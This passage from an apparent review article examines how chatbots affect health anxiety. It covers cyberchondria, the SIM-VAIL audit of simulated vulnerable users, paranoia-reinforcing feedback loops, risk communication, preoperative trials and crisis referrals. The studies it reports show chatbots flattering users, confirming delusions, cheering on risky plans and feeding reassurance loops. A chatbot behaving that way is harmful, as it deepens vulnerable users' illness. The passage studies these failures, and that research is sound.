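Researchers studied a similar problem with search engines long before ChatGPT. They call it cyberchondria, which means excessive or repeated online health searches that come with increased anxiety and continue despite the harm they do. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, that found a strong correlation (0.63, where 1 is perfect) between cyberchondria and health anxiety. Some correlation is guaranteed because the definition of cyberchondria already includes anxiety. Anxious people may also search more, so the figure doesn't show how much anxiety the searching causes.

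*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a 2016 study by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved. These results may not carry over to chatbots. A page of search results often lists frightening diseases, whereas a chatbot can give one calm answer that fits the user's description. A chatbot may therefore bring more relief in the moment, which would make the user more likely to come back.

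Surveys of chatbot use have the same problem with cause and effect. *New Horizons in Higher Education* surveyed 298 students of medicine and other health sciences in the United Arab Emirates about chatbots and their mood. Among those with at least moderate anxiety, 75% had talked to an AI chatbot, compared with 56% of the less anxious students. Anxiety may have led students to chatbots, chatbots may have made them anxious, or a third factor may explain the gap. For example, chatbot use was more common in the later years of study, which may be more stressful. The survey also measured anxiety in general and asked only whether students had ever talked to a chatbot, so it is weak evidence about health worries or repeated questions.

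*Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* concludes that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people with health anxiety to a chatbot that answers every repeated question or one that gently limits its answers, then measure their anxiety after each chat and again several weeks later. If the reassurance argument is right, the first group should be less anxious than the second group right after each chat, but more anxious several weeks later.

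### An audit with 810 simulated conversations

The largest study of the wider problem, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, February 2026), used simulated users and introduced a testing method called SIM-VAIL. Nature Medicine published a revised version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, that August. A vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop is a conversation in which the chatbot's replies, though they would support most people, repeatedly strengthen whatever keeps this particular user ill.

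The 30 simulated users each combined one of five vulnerabilities with one of six intents. The intents were to have a belief confirmed, get permission for something risky, get reassurance or support for avoiding something, become dependent on the chatbot, play down symptoms, or glorify them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and steered each conversation towards the intent without stating it. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which gave 810 conversations of at most ten turns.

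An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10 on 13 mental-health scales. The scales covered general concern, the quality of the support, and risks such as sycophancy, dependence and reassurance loops. The team scored both whole conversations and individual turns, to see when a conversation began to go wrong.

| Simulated vulnerability | How a supportive reply could do harm | Overall concern | Rise during the conversation |
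|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | It agrees that the neighbours are spying on the user | Among the highest | Steep |
| Mania | It cheers on plans that leave no time for sleep | Among the highest | Steep |
| Depression | It treats the user's withdrawal from friends as reasonable | Intermediate | Gradual |
| Insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment) | It promises never to leave | Intermediate | Gradual |
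| OCD | It answers every request for reassurance | Lowest | Gradual |

The replies also varied with the user's intent. They were most concerning when users glorified their symptoms or sought dependence, and least concerning when users wanted reassurance. Some combinations of vulnerability and intent led to especially bad replies, such as when a depressed user presented suffering as a sign of depth. The same chatbots gave less concerning replies to simulated users without any vulnerability.

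Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest for overall concern and Grok 4 highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except in the Grok family. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current models. In 518 of the 810 conversations, at least one reply scored 7 or more for concern and the conversation then continued. Two of these were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rest made up about 72% of the other eight chatbots' conversations.

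Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users and scored individual turns, including some of its own, which could have biased the results in its favor. To check, the team had four models judge the conversations again. On average, these models rated their own replies 0.9 points less concerning than the other judges did, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the difference was only 0.2 points, too little to explain its lead. The University of Oxford stresses that the 72% is not an estimate of how often chatbots behave badly in ordinary use, because the simulated users were designed to push them into it.

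### Did clinicians agree with the scores?

For the published version, 27 British and American doctors rated 375 exchanges, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply. They found the simulated messages fairly realistic, with 80% of ratings at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of concern correlated at 0.49 with the LLM judge's. When two doctors rated the same exchanges, their ratings correlated at only 0.41.

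The judge's scores therefore agreed with a doctor's about as well as another doctor's would have, but none of them agreed very closely. The doctors' expertise was also uncertain, since only 11 gave a specialty and most of those were family or general doctors. The judge's scores agreed much better with those of a psychiatrist who rated whole conversations, but this was Weilnhammer, the study's lead author. The judge's scores seem good enough to compare large groups of conversations but are a poor basis for judging a single reply.

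### Escalation and recovery

Concern tended to rise as conversations went on. The risk in each conversation followed one of four patterns. It stayed low throughout, climbed gradually, jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell. A test with a single message would miss most of these differences.

Rising scores alone don't prove a loop. A peer reviewer pointed out that a chatbot might get worse in any long conversation with someone in trouble, whatever that person wrote. In response, the team ran two experiments on the conversations that contained a highly concerning reply. In the first, they rewrote the user's preceding message to be less insistent, and the chatbot's new reply was much safer, which shows that chatbots were reacting to what the user wrote.

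In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The next reply scored 0.68 points lower for concern than in the original version, and the fifth scored 0.42 points lower. The improvement lasted, but it was small on a ten-point scale. It may not have depended on the user, because a chatbot also processes its own earlier replies, and a safer reply could make the next one safer even if the user's behaviour stayed the same. The simulated users did become slightly less forceful, but they still had instructions to push towards their intent, so this is weak evidence of how a real person would react.

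### Trade-offs between risks

Weilnhammer and colleagues also examined which risks occurred together. One general pattern accounted for 62% of the variation in the scores. It ranged from conversations with good support and little risk of most kinds to those with sycophancy, strengthened false beliefs and encouragement of risky actions. A second pattern, which accounted for 8.5%, separated conversations with more dependence, avoidance and reassurance from those with more stigma and encouragement to harm others.

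The researchers infer that reducing one risk could increase another. For example, training a chatbot to sound less cold and judgmental might make lonely users more attached to it. This is plausible, but judging by the scores, most risks seem to rise and fall together. The researchers did not test the inference by changing a chatbot to reduce one risk and then measuring the others.

### Why concern was lowest for OCD

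SIM-VAIL at first seems to count against the reassurance argument. Some simulated users with OCD had instructions to demand certainty and guarantees whenever doubt returned, as in the reassurance cycle, but concern was low for both OCD and reassurance seeking. It rose mainly when users with OCD sought dependence on the chatbot or help with risky actions, which for them meant making their rituals more efficient.

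The chatbots may have handled these users well. But the top of the concern scale is "clearly harmful behavior", with examples such as deception and support for harmful actions, and a kind answer to a worried person rarely fits that description. On the second pattern of risks, conversations with OCD users fell on the side of dependence, avoidance and reassurance, so when something did go wrong with these users, it was more likely to be the kind of harm the argument predicts.

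Scoring turns individually is especially likely to miss the harm of repeated reassurance. The doctors' instructions included an example of a safe reply to a user who fears that unwanted thoughts of hurting their girlfriend reveal a secret wish. The chatbot says that the user's distress suggests the opposite, and recommends a therapist. This is accurate and kind as a first answer, but by the ninth time in one evening it would be part of the user's ritual of seeking reassurance. Neither the doctors nor a judge scoring single turns would know how many times the chatbot had already given that answer.

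Ten turns are also too few to show a habit that forms over weeks, and a simulated user has no anxiety that could get worse. The low score suggests that reassurance is less acutely dangerous than encouraging a manic user to stop sleeping, but it doesn't show whether reassurance keeps anxiety going. Saini and Bailen (2026), a psychiatrist and a psychologist, argue in *Whatever Your Chatbot Is Saying, It Isn't Therapy* that comforting replies are a much more common problem than replies that strengthen delusions. This is a clinical judgment rather than a count, but if they are right, a mild harm to very many users could add up to a serious problem.

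Another peer reviewer noted that people who know nothing about OCD usually give reassurance too, and asked whether AI should do better. The researchers think it should, because chatbots are always available, often seem authoritative and reach huge numbers of people, while a friend who reassures too much affects one person.

### Beliefs that grow in both directions

Unlike reassurance, agreement confirms the user's fear. If the man writes that his doctor must have missed something, an agreeable chatbot may reply that he is right to be suspicious.

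Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, explain how such a belief could grow on both sides of a conversation. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. People tend to prefer information that fits what they already believe, and they give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. Developers train chatbots on these ratings, so the chatbots learn to agree. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, and the user states it more firmly. The chatbot's next reply draws on that firmer statement and tends to go further as well. The user may mistake the agreement for an independent opinion, although it largely repeats their own view.

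Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations between a user with some degree of paranoia and a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. GPT-4o-mini played both roles, and another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Each conversation began with the user wondering why coworkers hadn't invited them to lunch. After controlling for how paranoid each side had been before, more paranoid chatbot messages tended to be followed by more paranoid user messages (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's influence on the chatbot was similar (0.45).

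The influence therefore ran both ways, but both sides were copies of the same model, and some of the chatbots had instructions to encourage paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues call much of their account speculative and say nobody knows how common the process is. Two of them have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics. They expect isolated people to be at greater risk, partly because they have fewer chances to check a belief with someone else.

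### Accepting the feeling without confirming the fear

Many people would be worse off if chatbots stopped comforting them. Validation gave a small extra benefit in Li and Shih's experiment on anger. Participants in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* found their chatbot emotionally validating while their symptoms fell, although that pilot had no control group. Dohnány and colleagues also cite users who reported more happiness or fewer suicidal thoughts. Most people who ask once about a swollen gland probably want information, which a calm answer provides.

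The published SIM-VAIL paper accepts this point, describing validation, reassurance and normalisation (explaining that an experience is common) as possible therapeutic tools that become a concern when they endorse a harmful belief or feed a reassurance loop. One of its peer reviewers noted that validating emotions is a foundation of good therapy, even for psychosis. A chatbot could tell the user whose colleagues went to lunch without them that being left out hurts, and that it doesn't know why the colleagues did it.

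### The fifth "are you sure it isn't cancer?"

Suppose the man found the lump three days ago, after a cold. The chatbot's first answer said that a swollen gland was the most likely cause and that he should see a doctor if the lump grew or was still there after two weeks. He has now asked for the fifth time this evening whether it is sure. Here is one possible reply:

> "Yes, I'm sure. You've just had a cold, and a gland that feels soft and moves under your finger is almost never cancer. You have nothing to worry about, so try to get some sleep."

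He will probably feel better for a while. But the chatbot has claimed a certainty it can't have, and if the lump doesn't go away, he could delay seeing a doctor because he was told it was "nothing to worry about". The chatbot has also given him two new things to check, so he will probably press the lump to see whether it is soft and moves, and then ask what it means if he can't tell.

A second reply accepts his fear without trying to remove the doubt:

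> "You've asked me this several times tonight, and the doubt seems to come back each time. That sounds exhausting. I can't be certain, and I don't think another answer would help for long. Nothing you've told me has changed, so the plan is still to see a doctor if the lump grows or is still there after two weeks. Could you leave the question open for half an hour and do something else, even if you're still worried?"

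This reply keeps the medical advice, so he still knows when to get help. The chatbot doesn't ask about new symptoms, because that would send him looking for them. If he mentions one himself, such as trouble swallowing, the chatbot should treat it as a new medical question and answer it properly.

The second reply would be wrong the first time he asked, when he needed information. It could also be wrong the fifth time if he had not understood the earlier answers, so the chatbot might first check whether something was unclear. The reply may feel like a refusal to a frightened person, and he can ask another chatbot instead. Abbasi Jondani suggests that chatbots detect repeated questions, gently point users towards other people or professional help, and set soft time limits. But a therapist would normally agree on such a limit with the patient first, and a chatbot could similarly ask the man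 whether he wants it to stop answering this question for the night. Someone who already knows they have OCD could set the limit in advance, on a calm day when it is easier to accept.

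## Giving medical information without frightening patients

A single alarming answer can start the cycle of repeated questions, even if it is accurate. The woman who asked the night before her knee operation whether people ever wake up under anaesthetic was told only true things, but she lay awake afterwards. A chatbot should avoid frightening patients like her without hiding anything they need to know.

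### How accurate information causes alarm

A chatbot that lists possible causes of a headache may put a brain tumour ahead of tension and poor sleep. Readers can easily assume the first cause listed is the most likely, or at least the one to worry about. Length can mislead them too. If a reply describes a rare complication in three sentences and the usual recovery in half a sentence, the patient will probably remember the complication.

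If a chatbot mentions a risk without a number, the patient has to guess one. "There is a risk of stroke" could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000. Words such as "common" don't help much. In European medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, and many patients would guess a higher figure. Relative risks can also mislead. A drug that doubles the risk of a blood clot sounds dangerous, but it may only raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

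Many people who read the word "lesion" think of cancer, although it can mean any area of abnormal tissue. Translating such terms solves only part of the problem. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "T2 hyperintensity", a bright area on one type of MRI image. A patient can learn what the term means and still not know that the finding may be harmless.

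A chatbot may also give a prognosis that the patient didn't ask for. Suppose a man starting chemotherapy asks what to eat when he feels sick, and the reply begins with the five-year survival rate for his cancer. He may have chosen not to ask his oncologist for that figure. It is also an average over people diagnosed years ago, at various ages and stages of the disease, so it may be a poor estimate for him.

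People who expect a side effect are more likely to feel it, even if they have taken a dummy pill. This is called the nocebo effect. A patient who reads a list of twenty side effects may start watching for dizziness, blame the new tablet for an ordinary light-headed moment and stop taking it. The chatbot can't leave out side effects altogether, because some are reasons to call a doctor. It could begin with those and explain what to do about them, then say how many people take the drug without trouble and offer the full list to anyone who wants it.

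### Deciding what to tell a patient

Some patients look for every detail about a threat, while others prefer not to dwell on it. A chatbot usually can't tell from one question which kind of patient it is talking to, but it can ask, "Would you like a short overview, or the detailed risks as well?" Asking is most important before giving a prognosis, but in an emergency the chatbot should first advise the user to get help.

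When a patient asks about a risk, the chatbot should give the absolute risk, meaning how many people out of a fixed number have the problem. It helps to give both outcomes, for example that 2 in 1,000 patients get an infection and 998 don't. Comparisons are easier to follow if every risk is out of the same number of people, since a worried reader can mistake 1 in 200 for a bigger risk than 1 in 25. The figures should come from a source the clinic has approved, and if there is no good figure, the chatbot should say so.

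Patients also want to know what will happen next. For *Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the questions people asked before surgery for urinary stones. Many concerned complications or pain, but patients also asked whether to keep taking their blood pressure tablets, how long they would need help at home and what their insurance would cover. A chatbot can answer many questions like these in a sentence, and the answers help patients plan.

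Other questions need a clinician who knows the patient's history, such as whether to stop a blood thinner before an operation, what a new result means alongside older ones, or how long the patient is likely to live. The chatbot can explain why a clinician should answer and help the patient word the question.

### When keeping a patient calm does harm

A chatbot could lower patients' anxiety by leaving out bad news, and a developer who judged it only by anxiety scores might reward this. Some facts are material, meaning they could change what a patient decides or does. These include the serious risks of an operation, the alternatives to it and the symptoms that call for a trip to hospital. If a chatbot withholds such facts to keep someone calm, it takes a decision away from them. Donner, Knauer and colleagues point out in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* that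 doctors have a legal and ethical duty to give patients adequate information before surgery.

Patients can still choose not to hear a prognosis. The chatbot can respect that and tell them their clinician will discuss it whenever they are ready. But if the patient is about to choose between a gruelling treatment and a gentler one, the prognosis matters to that decision, and the clinician needs to know that the patient hasn't heard it.

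Patients can be very satisfied with a clear explanation and still miss its most important point when that point is painful. *OncoEducate* describes a pilot with 20 patients who were starting palliative treatment for advanced kidney, prostate or urinary tract cancer. Palliative treatment aims to control a disease or ease its symptoms, but not to cure it. Each patient got an AI-written handout that a clinician had checked. The median readability rating was 7 out of 7, yet only 65% of patients correctly identified their treatment as palliative. Without a comparison group, the pilot can't show whether the handout helped or hindered their understanding.

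### Rewriting an answer about a lung nodule

Suppose a woman of 48 has a chest scan after a car accident. She has never smoked or had cancer. The report mentions a "4 mm solid nodule in the right lower lobe, indeterminate", and she asks a chatbot what that means. Here is an alarming answer:

> "An indeterminate pulmonary nodule can be a primary lung cancer or a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere in the body. It can also be an infection such as tuberculosis, or a benign granuloma. Lung cancer causes more deaths than any other cancer, and survival is much lower once it has spread. Please see a doctor as soon as possible."

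Each statement about nodules and cancer is true, but together they give her a badly wrong idea of her own situation. The Fleischner Society, an international group of specialists in chest imaging, published guidelines in 2017 for nodules that doctors find by chance. It puts the risk of cancer below 1% for solid nodules smaller than 6 mm, and it doesn't recommend routine follow-up scans for people at low risk. A better answer would use that figure:

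> "A nodule is a small spot in the lung. Yours is about the size of a peppercorn, and 'indeterminate' means that the scan alone can't show what it is. Most spots this small are harmless, and many are scars from an old infection. Cancer is possible but unlikely, since fewer than 1 in 100 solid nodules under 6 mm are cancerous. People who have never smoked and have no other risk factors usually don't need another scan. This isn't urgent, but please check it with the doctor who ordered the scan, who knows your history. You could ask, 'Do I need a follow-up scan, and if so, when?' Would you like to know more about nodules, or is that enough for now?"

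The new answer still mentions cancer, because she would probably think of it anyway and has a right to know that the scan hasn't ruled it out. But it puts the most likely explanation first and gives the odds of cancer. It leaves out the survival statistics because they describe people with lung cancer, which she almost certainly doesn't have. Instead of telling her to see a doctor "as soon as possible", it suggests a question she can ask at an ordinary appointment.

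The same reply could be dangerous for another patient. The guidelines don't cover people who are under 35, have a known cancer or have a weakened immune system. For a single solid nodule larger than 8 mm, the Fleischner Society recommends that doctors consider another scan at three months, a PET scan or a biopsy. If a smoker with a 12 mm nodule got the peppercorn reply, he would feel calmer and might skip a test that could find cancer. Developers should therefore store the 1% figure with the conditions under which it applies, have the chatbot check those conditions before using the figure, and update both when the guidelines change.

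### Explanations of scan results

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act requires that patients get immediate access to their electronic health records. Many therefore read their scan reports before a clinician has explained them, and some paste them into a chatbot.

Alarifi and colleagues tested whether a simpler report is less worrying. They randomly assigned 803 online volunteers to read either a radiologist's report on a brain MRI or a version that ChatGPT had simplified. Average comprehension was 5.61 out of 7 with the original and 5.78 with the simplified version. Worry hardly differed, at 3.23 and 3.24 on a scale from 1 to 5.

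People who understood more also tended to worry slightly more, with a correlation of 0.18. Alarifi and colleagues call this a "paradox of clarity" and suggest that technical language may protect some patients from alarm, which goes further than their results support. The correlation accounts for only about 3% of the differences in worry, and careful readers may both understand more and take the report more seriously. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it shows no difference in worry. However, it is a weak test of clarity because the simplified version improved understanding only a little and nobody was reading about their own brain.

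Other studies found slightly more benefit from plain language. According to *The impact of different radiology report formats on patient information processing*, a systematic review, people who read hypothetical reports in lay language were calmer and felt more in control than those who read traditional ones. But studies that added summaries, glossaries and drawings found no significant difference in anxiety.

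Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, studied 100 patients who had been hospitalized with a heart attack or heart failure and were having another heart ultrasound. The patients first got the standard report, then an explanation written by the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and checked by a clinician. The explanation compared the scan with an earlier one, described any abnormality in plain words and answered questions the patient was likely to have.

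The patients filled in a six-question version of the STAI, scored from 6 to 24. Their average anxiety was 8.4 after the scan, 20.1 after the standard report and 12.8 after the explanation, so they were still more anxious at the end than before they read anything. All of them got the two reports in the same order, so some of the fall may have been due to the passage of time.

The scores are also strangely uniform. The published averages and spreads are what one would get if 62 patients had gone from 8 to 19 after the standard report and the other 38 had gone from 9 to 22. Real patients' answers normally vary far more, so the size of these changes is hard to trust until another team repeats the study.

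Before the study with patients, the researchers had the model write 60 test reports, and one included the wrong inference that the patient needed a pacemaker. A mistake like that could terrify a patient if no clinician checked the text first. Both experiments used scans, and patients may react differently to an explanation of a blood test or a biopsy.

### Trials before surgery and cancer treatment

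Randomised trials have also tested chatbots that answer patients' questions before treatment. In a 2024 trial, 100 adults awaiting surgery under general anaesthetic either received standard information from nurses or talked to ChatGPT-3.5. Among the 85 who finished, anxiety fell in the ChatGPT group and stayed about the same in the nurse group, but the groups' scores did not differ overall. Some patients were dissatisfied with the chatbot or had difficulties with it. ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date, and later trials used newer models.

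In most of these trials, the chatbot supplemented the staff's work with patients. In *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), surgeons shortened each patient's question to 20 words or fewer, staff entered it into ChatGPT, and the surgeon checked and explained the answer. Patients in the comparison group asked a surgeon who worked without ChatGPT.

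In the urinary-stone trial, every patient had a standard consultation 12 hours before surgery. Patients then spent another half hour putting questions to ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot or a urologist. The chatbots therefore replaced only an extra session with a doctor, not the standard consultation.

The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reports a trial in Shanghai with 268 men awaiting prostate surgery. Communication took an average of 10.8 minutes for men who got personalised answers from an AI system and 19.4 minutes for those who had only the standard conversation. However, BiotechHunter's *AI-LLM Communication Aid in Prostate Cancer Care (AI-CAP)* describes a plan for researchers to verify every AI answer before a patient saw it, and a hospital would have to subtract the time this takes from the time saved.

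*Effect of a ChatGPT-based digital counseling intervention on anxiety and depression* (2025) compared counselling that used ChatGPT with standard education by clinicians, in cancer patients at two centres who had not yet had chemotherapy.

*The Impact of ChatGPT on Preoperative Anxiety and Postoperative Depression* is the protocol for a Turkish trial planned for 300 women having a caesarean section. All of them saw a doctor, and half also had 15 to 20 minutes to ask ChatGPT up to ten questions. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN register, *The impact of ChatGPT on preoperative anxiety and postoperative depression* (2026), shows that the trial ended in December 2024. The team registered it only in March 2026 and posted no results with the entry.

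*Application of Narrative and AI-Assisted Follow-Up After Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* (2025), a trial published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, compared a factual account of the risks of painkillers with a version that added filmed stories from patients. Both groups had access to a chatbot, so the trial did not test the chatbot's effect.

For two of the trials, the table gives anxiety scores from the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS), which range from 0 to 21.

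| Patients | Comparison | Anxiety scale | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 before general anaesthetic | ChatGPT-3.5 or nurses | STAI | Before surgery | Fell with ChatGPT, stable with nurses, no overall difference between groups |
| 60 having a knee replacement | Surgeon with or without ChatGPT | HADS | After consent; day 5 after surgery | 10.5 with ChatGPT, 12.8 without; then 8.3 and 10.7 |
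| 75 having urinary-stone surgery | ChatGPT, Ernie Bot or urologist | Short STAI | Right after the session; 3 hours before and after surgery | Fell most with the urologist, then ChatGPT, then Ernie Bot |
| 160 starting chemotherapy | ChatGPT counselling or clinician-led education | HADS | Before the second cycle | Median 6 with ChatGPT, 8 without |
| 268 having prostate surgery | AI-assisted or standard communication | GAD-7 | Planned for 24 hours afterwards | Median 3.5 with AI, 6.5 without |
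| 300 having a caesarean | Doctor with or without ChatGPT | STAI, state part | Right after the session | No results posted |
| 475 after circumcision | Facts alone or facts with stories; chatbot in both groups | GAD-7 | During the 30 days after surgery | Rose from 2.1 to 10.0 with facts alone, and from 2.2 to 7.1 with stories |

The knee, chemotherapy and prostate trials favour the chatbot, but other studies of AI for people with cancer are less consistent. *Artificial intelligence to meet the psychosocial needs of cancer patients*, a review of randomised trials, includes one that gave women a chatbot and educational videos during radiotherapy for breast cancer. That trial found no overall effect, only lower anxiety among women under 50.

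In the urinary-stone trial, where patients spent half an hour with either a urologist or a chatbot, the urologists calmed patients most. ChatGPT came second, although patients asked it about twice as many questions, and it made three errors while the urologists made none. Ernie Bot's answers were accurate but more cautious and less detailed, and three hours before surgery its group's anxiety was no longer clearly below the starting level. With 25 people in each group, the difference between the chatbots could have several causes, but it gives some reason to doubt that the most cautious answer is the most calming. No group received only the standard consultation, so the trial can't show how much ChatGPT added to it.

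Extra attention could explain some of the benefit in other trials. If the women who used ChatGPT before a caesarean turn out to be calmer, the reason may be the additional 15 to 20 minutes they spent with a clinician. A fairer comparison would give both groups equal time. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen did this in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, though they didn't test a chatbot. Surgical patients who heard an explanation of AI in their care were less anxious before surgery than those who got the same amount of supportive conversation. This suggests that information can reduce anxiety more than attention alone, though the patients knew which conversation they were having.

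Patients in the chatbot trials also knew whether they had used a chatbot. Several of these trials are labelled single-blind, but only the doctors or the staff who assessed the results were blinded. Because patients rate their own anxiety, those who are pleased to get the new technology may report feeling calmer.

The prostate trial has two further problems. MedPath's *AI-LLM Communication Aid in Prostate Cancer Care (AI-CAP)* shows that the researchers planned to repeat the GAD-7, which covers the previous two weeks, after only 24 hours, so the three-point difference probably reflects how the men felt at the time. The researchers also assigned whole hospital rooms to one kind of communication or the other. Men who share a room can affect one another's mood, so the 268 men provide less evidence than they would have if assigned individually.

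A lower anxiety score also doesn't show that the answers were right. In the caesarean trial, clinicians were to correct ChatGPT's mistakes only after the women had filled in the anxiety questionnaire, so a false answer could have lowered a woman's score. In the chemotherapy trial, 88.5% of the answers were appropriate, and most of the inaccurate ones concerned diet or sexual health.

Donner and colleagues found many more errors in a small JMIR study of 36 people awaiting hip replacements. Doctors read ChatGPT's answers aloud and corrected any errors before the session ended. With ordinary ChatGPT, 15 of 39 answers (38%) contained false or misleading information, compared with 5 of 52 (10%) when ChatGPT could draw on a document about the hospital's procedures. The researchers measured anxiety only beforehand and assigned patients in order of arrival, so the study can't show whether either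 version calmed anyone. Most patients said they would prefer a less accurate human to a more accurate AI on its own.

In the circumcision trial, both groups became more anxious after surgery, probably in large part because of pain and swelling. Anxiety rose more in the group that got only the facts. Both groups had the chatbot, so it can't explain this difference, but the way staff present risks may matter. By the last measurement, the two groups had nearly the same score, about 5.4. Follow-up took staff 2.3 minutes with the chatbot and 7.9 minutes without it, but the time saved doesn't show that the chatbot made patients less anxious.

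Most of these trials excluded people especially likely to panic. The urinary-stone trial left out patients with severe anxiety disorders, and the prostate trial planned to leave out men with a history of serious mental illness, including anxiety disorders. The caesarean trial excluded women with any psychiatric history, and the circumcision trial excluded anyone who already scored 10 or more on the GAD-7. The remaining patients mostly had an ordinary fear of an operation, which good information can ease. The same detailed answers might give someone with health anxiety new things to worry about.

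## Referring users to human help

Some users need help a chatbot can't give, such as a physical examination or someone to stay with them overnight. The chatbot has to direct these users to people who can help. Referrals range from adding a phone number at the end of a reply to ending the conversation. The table lists six options, from least to most intrusive.

| Option | Who has to act | How quickly | If nobody answers |
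|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a crisis line in the reply | The user, by calling or texting | The number appears at once | The chatbot doesn't find out |
| Showing a banner with contact details | The user, by tapping it | The banner appears at once | The chat usually continues as before |
| Asking directly about safety | The chatbot asks, the user answers | In the next reply | The chatbot can't tell whether the user is safe, annoyed or in danger |
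| Alerting a trusted contact | Reviewers check the conversation, then the contact gets in touch | ChatGPT's reviewers aim for under an hour, and the contact may take longer | ChatGPT allows only one contact, so no other friend or relative gets the alert |
| Review by staff | A clinician reads the transcript and may phone the user | Within two hours in one pilot | Staff must decide whether to send emergency help |
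| Ending the conversation | The software stops, and a clinician may have to restart it | The chat stops at once but may not reopen for hours | The user stays locked out with a list of hotlines |

When a chatbot shows a crisis line, a banner or a question, nothing more happens unless the user responds. Alerts and staff reviews can bring help to someone who has stopped typing, but they also let another person know about a conversation the user may have thought was private.

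### Crisis lines and direct questions

A chatbot should answer crisis messages even when the rest of the product is unavailable. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn describes telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, that she was suicidal and needed help right away. She received a notice that she had reached her message limit until 1 p.m. and might be able to continue with a smaller model. Developers can prevent this by exempting crisis responses from usage limits.

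A chatbot can ask a user directly about suicide to find out what a detector can't determine, such as whether a man who "can't take it anymore" means his breakup or his life. Research has not shown that asking puts the idea of suicide into someone's head, as some developers may worry. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after researchers asked people about them. A 2018 meta-analysis by DeCou and Schumann also found no significant harm.

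These reviews are a good reason not to avoid the question, but they predate today's chatbots. Their participants usually answered a researcher, a clinician or a questionnaire in a study that had a plan for anyone at risk. A chatbot that asks the question needs a plan too. If the user says yes, the next reply has to help them reach someone. If the user doesn't answer, staff could take over the conversation, but a product without staff can do little more than leave the crisis number on the screen.

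### Whether users follow a referral

In a randomised trial published in 2019, before chatbots ran on large language models, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a way to make referrals more effective. The trial took place on Koko, a mental-health app that used a classifier to find posts that suggested a crisis and referred the users who wrote them to crisis services. Some of these users, chosen at random, also went through a short automated exchange about whatever might stop them from using the services.

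Only 22% of users in crisis rated themselves very likely to follow the referral. Common reasons for not following it were that they just wanted to chat or their thoughts were too intense. At a follow-up several hours later, use of crisis services was 23% higher among those who had gone through the exchange. But only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and they reported their own use, so the true effect could be quite different.

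People who turn to today's chatbots in a crisis seem no keener on helplines. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had done so, and interviewed 16 clinicians and other mental-health experts. The survey ran in May and June 2025 on the website and in the newsletter of the non-profit Mental Health America. Each respondent described one memorable occasion. The survey defined a crisis broadly, as an emotional state that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping, and only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts.

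After the chat, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, and 16% went to sleep. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one respondent found the repeated recommendation frustrating. Zero out of 53 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.5%. The rate could be higher still among people who got a referral, since not every respondent mentioned one.

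The survey can't show that the chatbots led anyone to human help, because it had no comparison group and some people might have called a friend or therapist anyway. One respondent who described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" already had a regular therapist and phoned them the next morning. The sample probably also over-represents people with good experiences, because 79% were satisfied with the conversation. In the Essen clinic, by contrast, most patients who had used a chatbot in a crisis found it unhelpful.

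The respondents' reasons for choosing a chatbot help explain why offering a phone number achieved so little. About a third feared that other people would judge them, and 26% didn't want to be a burden. Using a helpline also means talking to a person, and more than half of the respondents had never tried one. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should prepare users to contact someone, for example by helping them choose a person or practise what to say. Koko's exchange about obstacles took a similar approach.

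Suppose an American user writes at two in the morning that she can't call anyone because her sister has work tomorrow. "Please call 988" gives her a number, but doesn't deal with her reason for staying silent. The chatbot could reply:

> "You don't want to wake your sister before work. The people at 988 are there all night, and you can text them if talking feels like too much. You could start with, 'I'm having a bad night and I don't want to be alone with it.' Would you like to send that now? Afterwards we could work out what to tell your sister tomorrow."

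This reply would be too slow for someone about to act on suicidal thoughts. That person needs the emergency number first, in a sentence short enough to take in.

### Trusted contacts

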